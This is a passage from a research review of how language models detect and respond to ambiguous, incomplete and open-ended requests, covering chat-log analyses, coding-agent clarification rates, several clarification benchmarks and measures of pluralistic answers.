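The Clay Matthews question would count as ambiguous under almost any definition. The *Family Guy* question fits Malaviya and colleagues' "incomplete" label at least as well as "ambiguous", because it leaves out a date, though they might well have treated it as an ordinary closed-ended question. Labels vary even for this one dataset. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reports the same result, but describes over 50% of the questions as "underspecified".

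The requests differ too. Min and colleagues studied short factual questions, which can have competing answers on Wikipedia, while most of the chat queries were open-ended, like a request for help with a cover letter.

Both figures can be right. The lower one better reflects how often people in chats use words with plainly different meanings. The higher one shows how often a short factual question has more than one defensible answer if someone looks hard enough. This doesn't mean that models should ask for clarification on half of all factual questions. Most people who ask about the Harry Potter film want the general release date, and a model can give that date and mention the premiere.

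### What happens in real conversations

Labels on requests don't show how models respond to them. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines this in three sets of English conversations. WildChat contains chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI models. The Bing Chat conversations come from Microsoft's chat service, which also ran on OpenAI models. MultiWOZ contains conversations between two people, one of them playing an automated assistant.

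"Grounding" is Clark's term for building common ground. Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each message with the kind of grounding it contained. These labels matter most here:

- **Clarify:** try to settle what the other side meant, as in "Do you want a story or plan to write one too?"
- **Follow up:** build on the last message by seeking something more, as in "Can you make it longer?"
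- **Repair:** correct a misunderstanding, as when a user explains that they wanted JavaScript rather than Python.
- **Reformulate:** put the same request in other words after it has failed.
- **Over-respond:** supply more than the other side reasonably asked for.

Three of the researchers checked the model's labels by labelling ten conversations from each dataset by hand. They agreed with each other fairly well after discussion, and the model's labels matched theirs reasonably closely. Much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

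| Share of turns | Users talking to a model | Models | Users talking to a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Over-respond | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |
| Repair | 18% | – | 3% | – |
| Reformulate | 5% | – | 4% | – |

The models rarely asked for clarification and very often gave more than the user had requested, which can be a way to hedge when a request is vague.

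The figures for repair and reformulation may be swapped. Shaikh and colleagues give 18% for repair, but they also write that session restarts, at 10.7%, are more common than repair. Either way, users corrected or rephrased their requests in roughly a quarter of their turns with a model.

A restart is a new conversation that opens by correcting or rephrasing a request the same person made within the previous 30 minutes. Shaikh and colleagues could look for restarts only in WildChat, among people who had used it more than once. Some people who restarted had presumably given up on a bad answer, but others may have liked the first answer, such as a poem, and wanted another. It is also hard to be sure that two WildChat conversations come from the same person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links conversations through scrambled internet addresses and removes likely shared networks, but still treats its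 results about individual users with caution.

Trouble in one turn also predicted trouble in the next. In WildChat, the probability that a user's first turn contained a repair or something similar was 0.12. When it did, the probability that the next turn also contained one was 0.30. In Bing Chat, the corresponding probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32.

Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, which suggests that the first failure helps cause the second. That may be true, but a difficult task or a fussy user would produce the same pattern. They also compare second turns that follow a failure with first turns. It would be fairer to compare them with second turns that follow no failure.

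The logs also don't show why the models asked so few questions. A developer can give a chat model standing instructions that users never see, and Shaikh and colleagues had no access to Bing Chat's. Microsoft might have told the model to avoid questions, or training might have made it less likely to ask them. The logged behaviour is also old. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the original WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and most involved GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.

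### The "three times less likely" figure

People often quote this study for the claim that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in that comparison are the users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, while the models clarified in 2% of theirs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often a human assistant would have asked.

Users and assistants have different roles in a conversation, so there is no obvious reason for their clarification rates to match. A long answer gives a user plenty to ask about, and 45% of the models' turns were over-responses. The human assistants in MultiWOZ are a closer comparison, and they also clarified in about 2% of their turns.

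That doesn't show the models asked often enough. MultiWOZ conversations are about errands such as finding a restaurant or booking a train, which are harder to misunderstand than the requests people bring to a chatbot. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparisons difficult.

The human assistants may also have asked for missing details in ways that the "clarify" label didn't capture. If someone wants a restaurant and the assistant asks about the price range, most people would call that a clarifying question, but this scheme could count it as a follow-up. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Since the researchers had trouble separating the two labels, the figures for clarification alone probably understate how much more initiative the human assistants took than the models did.

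Still, people often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which experts had marked ambiguous references to places. The listeners had picked a place and carried on without asking which one the speaker meant.

Users made repairs in 18% of turns with models, against 3% with human assistants, which is better evidence of a problem. But if the repair and reformulation figures for users of models have been swapped, the gap in repairs is only 5% against 3%, and the larger gap is in reformulation instead.

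### A benchmark made from the logs

Shaikh and colleagues turned part of WildChat into RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests. They wanted requests that would lead to further back-and-forth whatever a model replied. To find them, they trained a small model, the forecaster, to predict what a user would do next from the user's message alone. This is hard without seeing the reply, and the forecaster scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

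They then kept the requests for which the forecaster was correct and especially confident. If the forecaster predicted that the user would build on the answer, the model under test should ask a follow-up question. If the forecaster predicted a correction or clarification, the model should ask a clarifying question. Otherwise, the model should simply answer.

The seven models tested averaged 23.23%, below the 33% that a model would get by choosing at random among the three responses. GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model with reasoning training, both scored 25.26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 26.95%. The models were right 96.09% of the time when no question was necessary, but 2.22% of the time otherwise.

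The models almost never asked a clarifying question. The requests fall into four groups of about equal size, and only one needs no question, so a model that always answered directly would score around 25%. Always asking a clarifying question would score about 50%, because that is the right response for two of the groups.

The researchers used the forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to clarify or follow up, and its score rose to 54.48%. That is far above the other models' scores but only a little better than asking every time.

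RIFTS also gives no credit for other sensible responses. One request in the clarifying group is "What causes tailbone pain?" A model could list the common causes, say which symptoms need a doctor and invite the user to describe what happened. It would get zero unless the grader counted that invitation as a clarifying question. For other requests in the benchmark, a clarifying question is plainly the right response, such as when the user pastes in code without saying what to do with it.

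Newer models may well do better. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which uses a different test, reports that 12 older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on that test, though a model of that name asked almost no questions on RIFTS. Its *HumanAgencyBench* score fell with almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. How often a model asks evidently depends a lot on the requests and instructions it receives, so neither result should be treated as a measure of its general behaviour.

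### How the phrasing of a request affects the reply

More recent work on chat logs suggests that how people express a vague request matters as well as what they leave out. For *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) started with nearly 1.8 million opening messages from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had shared. They narrowed these down to 16,447 in which someone wanted help with a decision.

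Two people who want a laptop may ask for one in different ways. One gives a budget, a screen size and a minimum amount of memory, while the other writes, "any laptop you'd suggest? not really sure what I need". Baek and colleagues used a model to identify features of requests, such as firm constraints, named products and details about the user's situation, and then grouped the requests statistically into six styles.

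Models' replies included a clarifying question for 6.7% to 11.9% of requests, depending on the style. These rates are higher than the 2% in the earlier study, but they cover only first replies to requests for advice, and a different model did the labelling.

| Style | Asked for clarification | Gave a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no marked features | 6.7% | 67% |
| Detailed constraints | 6.8% | 59% |
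| Short and vague, with some personal context | 11.9% | 44% |
| Long, with little relevant information | 8.1% | 19% |

Users who were openly vague got the most questions. Those who wrote a lot but gave little useful detail got few direct answers and only slightly more questions than the baseline. That slight difference was no longer distinguishable from chance after Baek and colleagues controlled for topic, length, model and dataset.

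They conclude that models respond more to how a request presents the missing information than to how much is missing. A short admission of uncertainty readily prompts a question, while several paragraphs of background may look like a complete request. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the shortage of direct answers also appeared among the shortest requests, which had 3 to 14 tokens (words or pieces of words).

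Some of the long requests may not have been requests for advice. This style made up only 3% of messages about personal decisions, the largest topic, but 40% of those in a miscellaneous group. About two in five contained no question mark. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis using only messages with question marks, which eases the concern somewhat. They also removed duplicates, though that may not catch automated prompts that put new text into the same template. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found so many of these in the later WildChat data that it discards everything from September 2024 onwards.

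Even with better filtering, a log would contain only what users typed, not what they wanted. The two laptop buyers may have had different needs as well as different ways of writing, so we can't tell from the log whether the second would have got a better reply by phrasing the same need differently. Baek and colleagues therefore present their results as associations. To test whether wording affects the reply, researchers would have to fix the need in advance and vary only the wording.

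### How often coding agents stop to ask

Guessing can do more harm when a model acts instead of only talking. Coding agents edit files and run commands for a developer, so a wrong assumption early on can spoil a lot of later work. There are two sets of figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they conflict.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The text gives no exact rates, but the software company Cosmic, in a blog post about the study, puts the rates on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

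*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer questions in coding-agent logs that developers chose to publish. Claude Code stopped to ask in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. Users interrupted it slightly more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, whereas Anthropic found questions more common than interruptions.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks. Baumann and colleagues average over all turns, while the 16.4% figure covers only the hardest work. In their data, agents asked in 6.8% of turns where the developer wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% of turns where they wanted it explained or tested.

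The counting method may matter too. Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with a tool that Claude Code uses to offer the user a set of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed any questions the agent typed as ordinary text. Anthropic had Claude classify the sessions, and notes that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

In 13% of the stops that Anthropic recorded, Claude Code was clarifying a vague or incomplete request. In 35% it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 21% it was collecting test results or other diagnostic information. Offering a choice can also fill a gap in the instructions, so the share of stops that dealt with vague or incomplete requests could be anywhere from 13% to nearly half.

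Baumann and colleagues interpret their data as showing that developers made up for the agent's shortage of questions by correcting it afterwards. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. That figure includes cases where users changed their minds, and the labelling model's judgements of whether a message was pushback matched human judgement only 79% of the time. A question beforehand would have prevented some of these corrections, but nobody knows how many.

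For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 coding-agent sessions, over a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. The model attributed 44.10% of those misreadings to instructions that left out something important. For example, one developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled.

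Multiplying the two shares gives about 12% of all episodes. Asking more questions would therefore prevent some of the failures that developers complain about, but agents broke explicit instructions much more often, in 38.33% of episodes. The 12% is rough because causes are hard to identify from a transcript. Two human experts chose the same causes for only 65% of the episodes they both labelled.

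Tang and colleagues could count a misunderstanding only if the developer objected in the chat. They left preferences and values out of the analysis because a log can't reliably establish them. If a developer gets endless scrolling and keeps it, the log doesn't show whether they wanted it all along or never thought to ask for numbered pages.

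## Tests with ambiguous and incomplete questions

In a controlled test, unlike in a chat log, researchers know in advance what each question leaves out, so they can check whether a model detects the missing information and, separately, whether it does anything about it.

### Noticing ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie used 1,000 Google searches from the dataset usually called AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues had checked for competing answers. The annotators had found several answers to 575 of the questions and one answer to the other 425. Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer each question in one run. In another, they asked the models to judge whether it was ambiguous, using a definition that covered multiple interpretations and missing context. The table shows six of the models, including one of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

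| Model | Flagged, ambiguous questions | Flagged, clear questions | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

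The models hardly ever asked for clarification when they had to answer. Seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, at 4.9%. GPT-4o identified four out of five ambiguous questions as ambiguous in one run, but asked for clarification on only about one in 200 when it had to answer them.

Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing". The evidence for "not showing" is strong, but the evidence for "knowing" is weaker, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 62% of the clear questions. Qwen2.5 14B flagged clear and ambiguous questions at almost the same rate, so its judgments were almost useless for telling them apart. The dataset also contains 2,460 rewritten questions, each meant to have only one reading, and GPT-4o still flagged 65% of those. If it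 had asked for clarification every time it flagged a question, many of its requests would have been unnecessary.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. *What Is a Clarification?* made its own corrected set of 100 questions because it found missing and incorrect answers in AmbigQA. A model that flags a question labeled clear may have found a reading that the annotators missed.

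The "ambiguous" label is also a problem, because it covers questions that don't need clarification. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) gives the example "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?", which counts as ambiguous because both "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" are correct. A model can give both answers in one sentence, so it would be odd to ask the user which they meant. The ideal clarification rate on these 575 questions is therefore well below 100%, though presumably also well above 5%. Su and Cardie had also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged clarifying questions.

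Su and Cardie then repeated both runs with relevant Wikipedia passages added to each question. Clarification rates fell further, from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o stopped asking for clarification altogether. Most models also flagged fewer of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie infer that models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable and don't use them to look for other readings.

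In their results, the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o flagged fell by 18 percentage points when it was given the passages, but the share of clear questions it flagged fell by 26, so it got better at telling the two apart. The same was true of nine of the ten models. This suggests that the passages made most models better at judging ambiguity but less likely to ask about it, a wider gap between recognition and behaviour than the one Su and Cardie describe.

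When models correctly flagged a question as ambiguous, they gave a shared name as the reason more often than people did. They were less likely than people to identify an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

### A newer model that asks too readily

Su and Cardie tested only models from 2025 or earlier. In GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 according to *RealCLI* (2026), He and colleagues found nearly the opposite fault.

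Their test has 383 examples, most of them conversations with several turns, and the model has to decide whether the user's last question needs clarifying. The question does need clarifying in 104 examples. In one, an assistant has just described two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card". In another 200 examples, the question is obviously clear. The remaining 79 only look ambiguous. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" seems to need a follow-up, but the user has already said, "I work in the Northeast division."

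| Model | Correct on ambiguous | Correct on plainly clear | Correct on clear but ambiguous-looking | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, trained for the task | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol identified almost every ambiguous question, but it also asked for clarification on about half of the questions that the conversation had already made clear. Its overall score is lower than GPT-4o's, mainly because nearly three-quarters of the test questions are clear. If clear and ambiguous questions counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 79% and GPT-4o about 70%, so the newer model is better at telling them apart.

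That tendency may not appear in ordinary use. He et al. gave all the prompted models written rules for when and how to clarify, so the results show how well GPT-5.6 Sol applies such rules, not how often it asks for clarification without them.

They also checked the content of the clarifying questions, which often offer the user a list of options. About 93% of the options that GPT-5.6 Sol offered were correct, but it listed only 73% of the options it should have, and only 64% when it had retrieved documents. The card or division a user had in mind might therefore be missing from the list.

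Training on 3,509 examples raised the score of Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, from 64.8% to 96.6%. Part of that gain may come from learning patterns specific to this dataset, since the same process produced the training and test examples. But a closely related Granite model still outscored the prompted models on questions about banking and telecoms, which its training didn't cover, so the skill seems to transfer to some extent. When He and colleagues left the ambiguous-looking examples out of the training data, accuracy on borderline questions dropped sharply.

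### What people ask about

People don't clarify every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* examines 100 conversations from a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, sees a target structure made of coloured blocks and has to describe it to another, the builder, who can't see it.

The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions and 218 requests for confirmation. Most of the clarifying questions were about the task, such as "what color blocks?" and "how should they be oriented". The researchers also identified 40 references that experts had marked as having at least two possible meanings, including words like "that" and phrases like "the red end". They found only one case in which a later clarifying question came near one of these references.

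Ignoring the ambiguity was often sensible. When an architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" refers to. A wrong guess was also usually easy to fix, because the builder could place a few blocks, type "like that?" and move them if necessary. But guessing sometimes caused trouble. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead without asking and had to redo much of the work. A language model given the same conversation up to that point asked whether the architect wanted a mirror image.

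The researchers ran this comparison with four open models, mostly small. They conclude that models do the reverse of people, asking more about unclear references and less about unclear tasks. The evidence for this is weak. For ambiguous references to places, human builders asked no relevant questions, and the models asked between zero and five, depending on the model and prompt. One person judged which questions were relevant. The prompt for the builder's role also required the models to ask a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, which could easily account for five questions.

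The paper gives no matching count for questions about the task, and in several of its examples the models ask good ones. The difference in timing is clearer, since the human builders often acted first and checked afterwards, and none of the models did. But the models gave a single reply at each point in a recorded conversation, so they couldn't place a block and see how the architect reacted.

### Finding the missing fact

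Noticing that a question is incomplete is only useful if the model can also work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with puzzles that become solvable once the model learns one more fact. The paper calls these puzzles "underspecified", but they are incomplete by Malaviya and colleagues' definitions.

One of their examples reads: "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" Let *x₀* be the number of eggs she started with, *x₁* the number she ate and *y* the number left. Then

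*y* = *x₀* − *x₁*, with *x₁* = 1.

That leaves *y* = *x₀* − 1, which has no definite value until someone supplies *x₀*. The model can say that no question is needed, ask for *x₀* or ask for *x₁*. The only correct choice is to ask for *x₀*, because *y* depends on it and *x₁* is already given.

A general method for finding the missing information is to work backwards from the quantity the problem asks for. Here *y* depends on *x₀* and *x₁*, and *x₁* is known, so the missing value must be *x₀*. If the problem asked how much Janet would earn by selling the remaining eggs at $2 each, there would be one more step, from her earnings to *y* and then to *x₀*.

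The school maths problems in QuestBench take about two such steps on average and offer three or four options. The logic puzzles take about four steps and offer 38 options. They give rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model must pick the extra fact that would settle another claim about Alice. The planning puzzles take about seven steps and offer 46 options. The model has to rearrange blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start, and it must choose what to find out to plan the shortest sequence of moves.

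| Model | Maths in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

All four models did well on the maths and badly on the rest. An ordinary search program with a maximum depth of ten steps solved 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning ones.

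The models might have failed because the underlying puzzles were too hard for them. To check, Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. GPT-4o's score on planning rose from 24.5% to 33.4%, while its score on logic didn't change. The researchers conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to know what to ask about it.

The planning result supports this better than the logic result does. A logic puzzle was kept if the model solved at least one completed version of it, but each completed version has a true-or-false answer, which a model can guess correctly half the time. All 1,150 logic puzzles passed this filter for GPT-4o. A model is much less likely to produce a valid plan by guessing, and even on the planning puzzles where GPT-4o could produce one, it picked the right question only a third of the time.

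In another test, the models could answer "not sure" when a problem lacked a necessary fact. That was the correct answer for 41.8% of the planning problems, but GPT-4o gave it for 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6%. Noticing that something was missing also correlated only weakly with identifying what it was (0.09 to 0.29).

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, and newer models may do much better on the puzzles. The format also differs from a chat, where the model isn't given a list of possible questions. But a missing fact in a chat is often as obvious as the missing number of eggs in the Janet puzzle. Once a model has identified that a dose depends on a dog's weight, it isn't hard to work out what to ask.

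### Detecting ambiguity from disagreement

Models are unreliable when asked directly whether a question is ambiguous, so some researchers look at how much the models' answers vary on a question, such as the earlier one about who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a method of this kind.

1. **Collect answers.** Five different models answer the question. Suppose three say Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film, and two say Scarlett Johansson, from the 2016 one.
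2. **Group them by meaning.** "Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" go in the same group, which leaves one group of three and one of two.
3. **Measure the disagreement.** The measure is entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. It is 0 if all five models agree, 0.50 if one disagrees, 0.67 for a three-two split and 1.61 if every answer is different.
4. **Add a clarification and repeat.** One of the five models writes several possible clarifying questions and imagines a user's reply to each. If the question is "Which film?" and the reply is "The 1967 one", all five models should now say Holloway. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0. If the question is "Do you mean the English version?" and the reply is "Yes", the models probably split three to two again, and the entropy stays where it was. The system keeps the question that reduces entropy most.

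The fourth step can also separate unclear intent from missing knowledge. Suppose the question is about an obscure cartoon that none of the models knows, and they give five different names. The entropy is 1.61, which looks like severe ambiguity. If they still give five different names after the question is clarified with the year, the country and the character, the disagreement comes from missing knowledge. Disagreement that disappears after clarification suggests that the model should have asked. If the disagreement remains, the model should look the answer up or say that it doesn't know.

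Yang and colleagues use the initial entropy, with a threshold of 0.45, to decide whether to ask a clarifying question, and the fall in entropy only to choose which one to ask. If just one of five answers differs from the rest, the entropy is already 0.50, so this threshold flags every question on which the models disagree at all, and would also flag the one about the obscure cartoon.

They therefore add a second check, in which a model reads the question and judges whether anything essential is missing. The two checks measure roughly the same thing, but they disagreed on 52% of the training examples, and another model had to decide between them. Yang and colleagues got worse results when they trained models on the labels from either check alone than when they used both.

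Disagreement also misses any ambiguity that all the models resolve in the same way. If all five took "When did we become a unified country?" to be about the United States, as Llama 3.3 did in Huang's test, the entropy would be 0. Using several different models reduces this risk. On IN3, a test of vague task instructions, 88% of the requests were labelled as needing clarification. Five models answering once each flagged 73% of them, but repeated answers from a single model flagged only 34%, presumably because it usually interpreted a request the same way each time.

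The full procedure can take up to 25 model calls for one question, which is too slow and expensive for a chat. Yang and colleagues instead used it to label about 10,000 examples, then trained a small Llama model on them to decide in a single step whether to ask.

| Test | Correct before training | Correct after training | Correct if it always asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM test set | 61.4% | 81.9% | 61.9% |
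| IN3 | 78.7% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| CLAMBER | 54.9% | 65.2% | 50.0% |

The results look less impressive next to the last column, which follows from the share of requests that needed clarification. On IN3, the trained model did slightly worse than one that asked every time. CLAMBER is a fairer test because half of its requests need no clarification. The trained model was right about two times in three on that test. It still matched or beat ClariLM on most measures, although ClariLM, an earlier system, was trained on roughly 12 times as many examples.

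*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* takes a simpler approach and shows a model several of its own answers before it decides what to do. All six models in the study became more accurate, but they still had trouble telling whether their answers differed because of the question or because they had made something up. *What Is a Clarification?* tested the same approach and found that it usually did little better than choosing the same action every time.

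*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) examines whether answers are the right thing to measure, and proposes measuring variation in how a model interprets the question. This might help with questions that a model can interpret in several ways but can't answer under any interpretation.

### Answering several readings at once

A system that can list a question's readings could answer all of them instead of asking a clarifying question. Saparina and Lapata trained a small Qwen model to do this, using reinforcement learning with two rewards. For ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid answers the model found. If it gave two of the three states that ruled Silesia, it scored two-thirds. For clear questions, the reward was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so one right answer and three unnecessary ones scored a quarter.

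The training data needed only a list of valid answers for each question. Nobody had to write out each question's possible interpretations or any clarifying questions, which makes such data much easier to collect. Saparina and Lapata tested the method on conversational questions about a passage and on requests for database commands.

| Model | All valid answers found, conversation | All valid answers found, database | Share of answers correct on clear questions, conversation | Share of answers correct on clear questions, database |
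|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, instructions only | 45.5% | 3.8% | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| Much larger model, instructions only | 45.5% | 18.3% | 42.1% | 57.8% |
| Small model, supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 58.8% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 74.1% | 40.7% | 74.7% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning found the complete set of answers most often on both tasks. It also generalized best to an unfamiliar set of databases, where it found every valid answer for 49.1% of questions, compared with 9.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model more about the layout of the databases it had seen than about how to spot ambiguity.

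The drawback is that on clear questions in conversation, only about 41% of the listed answers were correct, no better than before training. The reward probably contributes to this, because it doesn't penalize extra answers to an ambiguous question. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than silently guessing one that is wrong. But someone who asks a clear everyday question might reasonably be annoyed to get two or three answers, some of them wrong.

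Three people checked 172 pairs of stated readings and answers, and about nine times out of ten they judged that the reading fitted its answer. Some of the readings that failed said only "The question is ambiguous", sometimes with the answer "Unknown".

Saparina and Lapata report that their model also beat a system trained to ask clarifying questions, scoring 83.0% for similarity to the correct answers against the other system's 75.1%. But the other system used an older base model, so the comparison doesn't show that listing answers is better than asking.

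Larger models may not need special training for this. *What Is a Clarification?* simply asked models to list every plausible answer to the 100 corrected questions. On a scale where 100 means a complete list with no errors, the small Qwen3 4B scored 23 and GPT-5.5 scored 68.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares asking with guessing more directly by having models talk to a simulated user. On AmbigQA questions, always asking for clarification cut the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8% and conversations more than doubled in length. The models repeated themselves and asked irrelevant questions. Accuracy also fell on database requests, from 66.2% to 61.7%. The best of the more selective strategies beat the default by only two or three percentage points, reaching 65.7% on AmbigQA questions and 68.7% on database requests. Real users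 would probably have abandoned some of the longer conversations, so the drawbacks of always asking are likely to be greater in practice.

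## Tests with subjective and open-ended requests

A question about who should care for elderly parents or a request for a poem has no single correct answer, but researchers can still score a model's replies. They can check whether the model says the question is a matter of judgement, how many of the views people hold appear in its reply, whether it adapts to a viewpoint the user has stated, and whether its answers match the spread of opinion in some population.

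The first check is easy to pass because *AbstentionBench* counts a caveat as a form of abstention, so a model could pass by replying "opinions differ" without telling the user what the opinions are. The other three checks require more, and correspond to three kinds of *pluralism* that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

### Three kinds of pluralism

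Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its *Overton window*, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

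Take the question "Should children look after parents in their old age?" Suppose a survey finds that 50% of people say yes, as a duty, 30% say only if the children are able and willing, and 20% say no, because care is the state's job.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers, usually in one reply. It would set out all three positions.

A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whatever standpoint it is given. For example, it should argue for duty if the user wants a traditional Confucian's answer, and for public care if the user wants the answer of someone who believes in a strong welfare state.

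A *distributionally pluralistic* model is as likely to give each answer as the population is. If 100 users asked for a one-line verdict, about 50 would get the first answer, 30 the second and 20 the third. One way to measure the mismatch is to add up the absolute differences between the model's shares and the survey's, then halve the total. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A model that always says "yes, it's a duty" scores ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5.

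A model can do well on one kind of pluralism and badly on another. The model that matches the survey perfectly still gives each user only one of the three views, while one that always explains all three never gives a verdict to compare with the survey. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population, such as to pilot a survey, and Overton pluralism for giving advice. They also ask which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open.

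*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used tests of distributional pluralism, OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which compare models' answers with survey results. Both use multiple-choice questions, which few people ask a chatbot. Someone who asks about elderly parents sees a single written reply, so the most relevant measure for ordinary chat is probably how many views that reply covers.

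### How many views models cover

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of people's views that the model includes, and *validity* as the share of the model's views that people actually hold. If people hold three positions on elderly parents, and a model gives all three plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/3 and its validity is 3/5. Tests need both measures because scoring only coverage would reward a model for listing as many views as possible, whether or not anyone holds them.

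The largest test of coverage so far is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and chose 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about everyday values, including the one about elderly parents. Each person completed three tasks for each of three questions.

1. They wrote a short answer giving their own view.
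2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented that view, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten answers by other participants, marking whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups whose members tended to agree, and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. The model's score is the average share of viewpoints covered, and a second version gives larger groups more weight.

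| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Larger groups count more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Imaginary model that covers one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |
| All eight models pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A perfect score is 1. When the score gives larger groups more weight, a model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score higher than seven of the eight real models.

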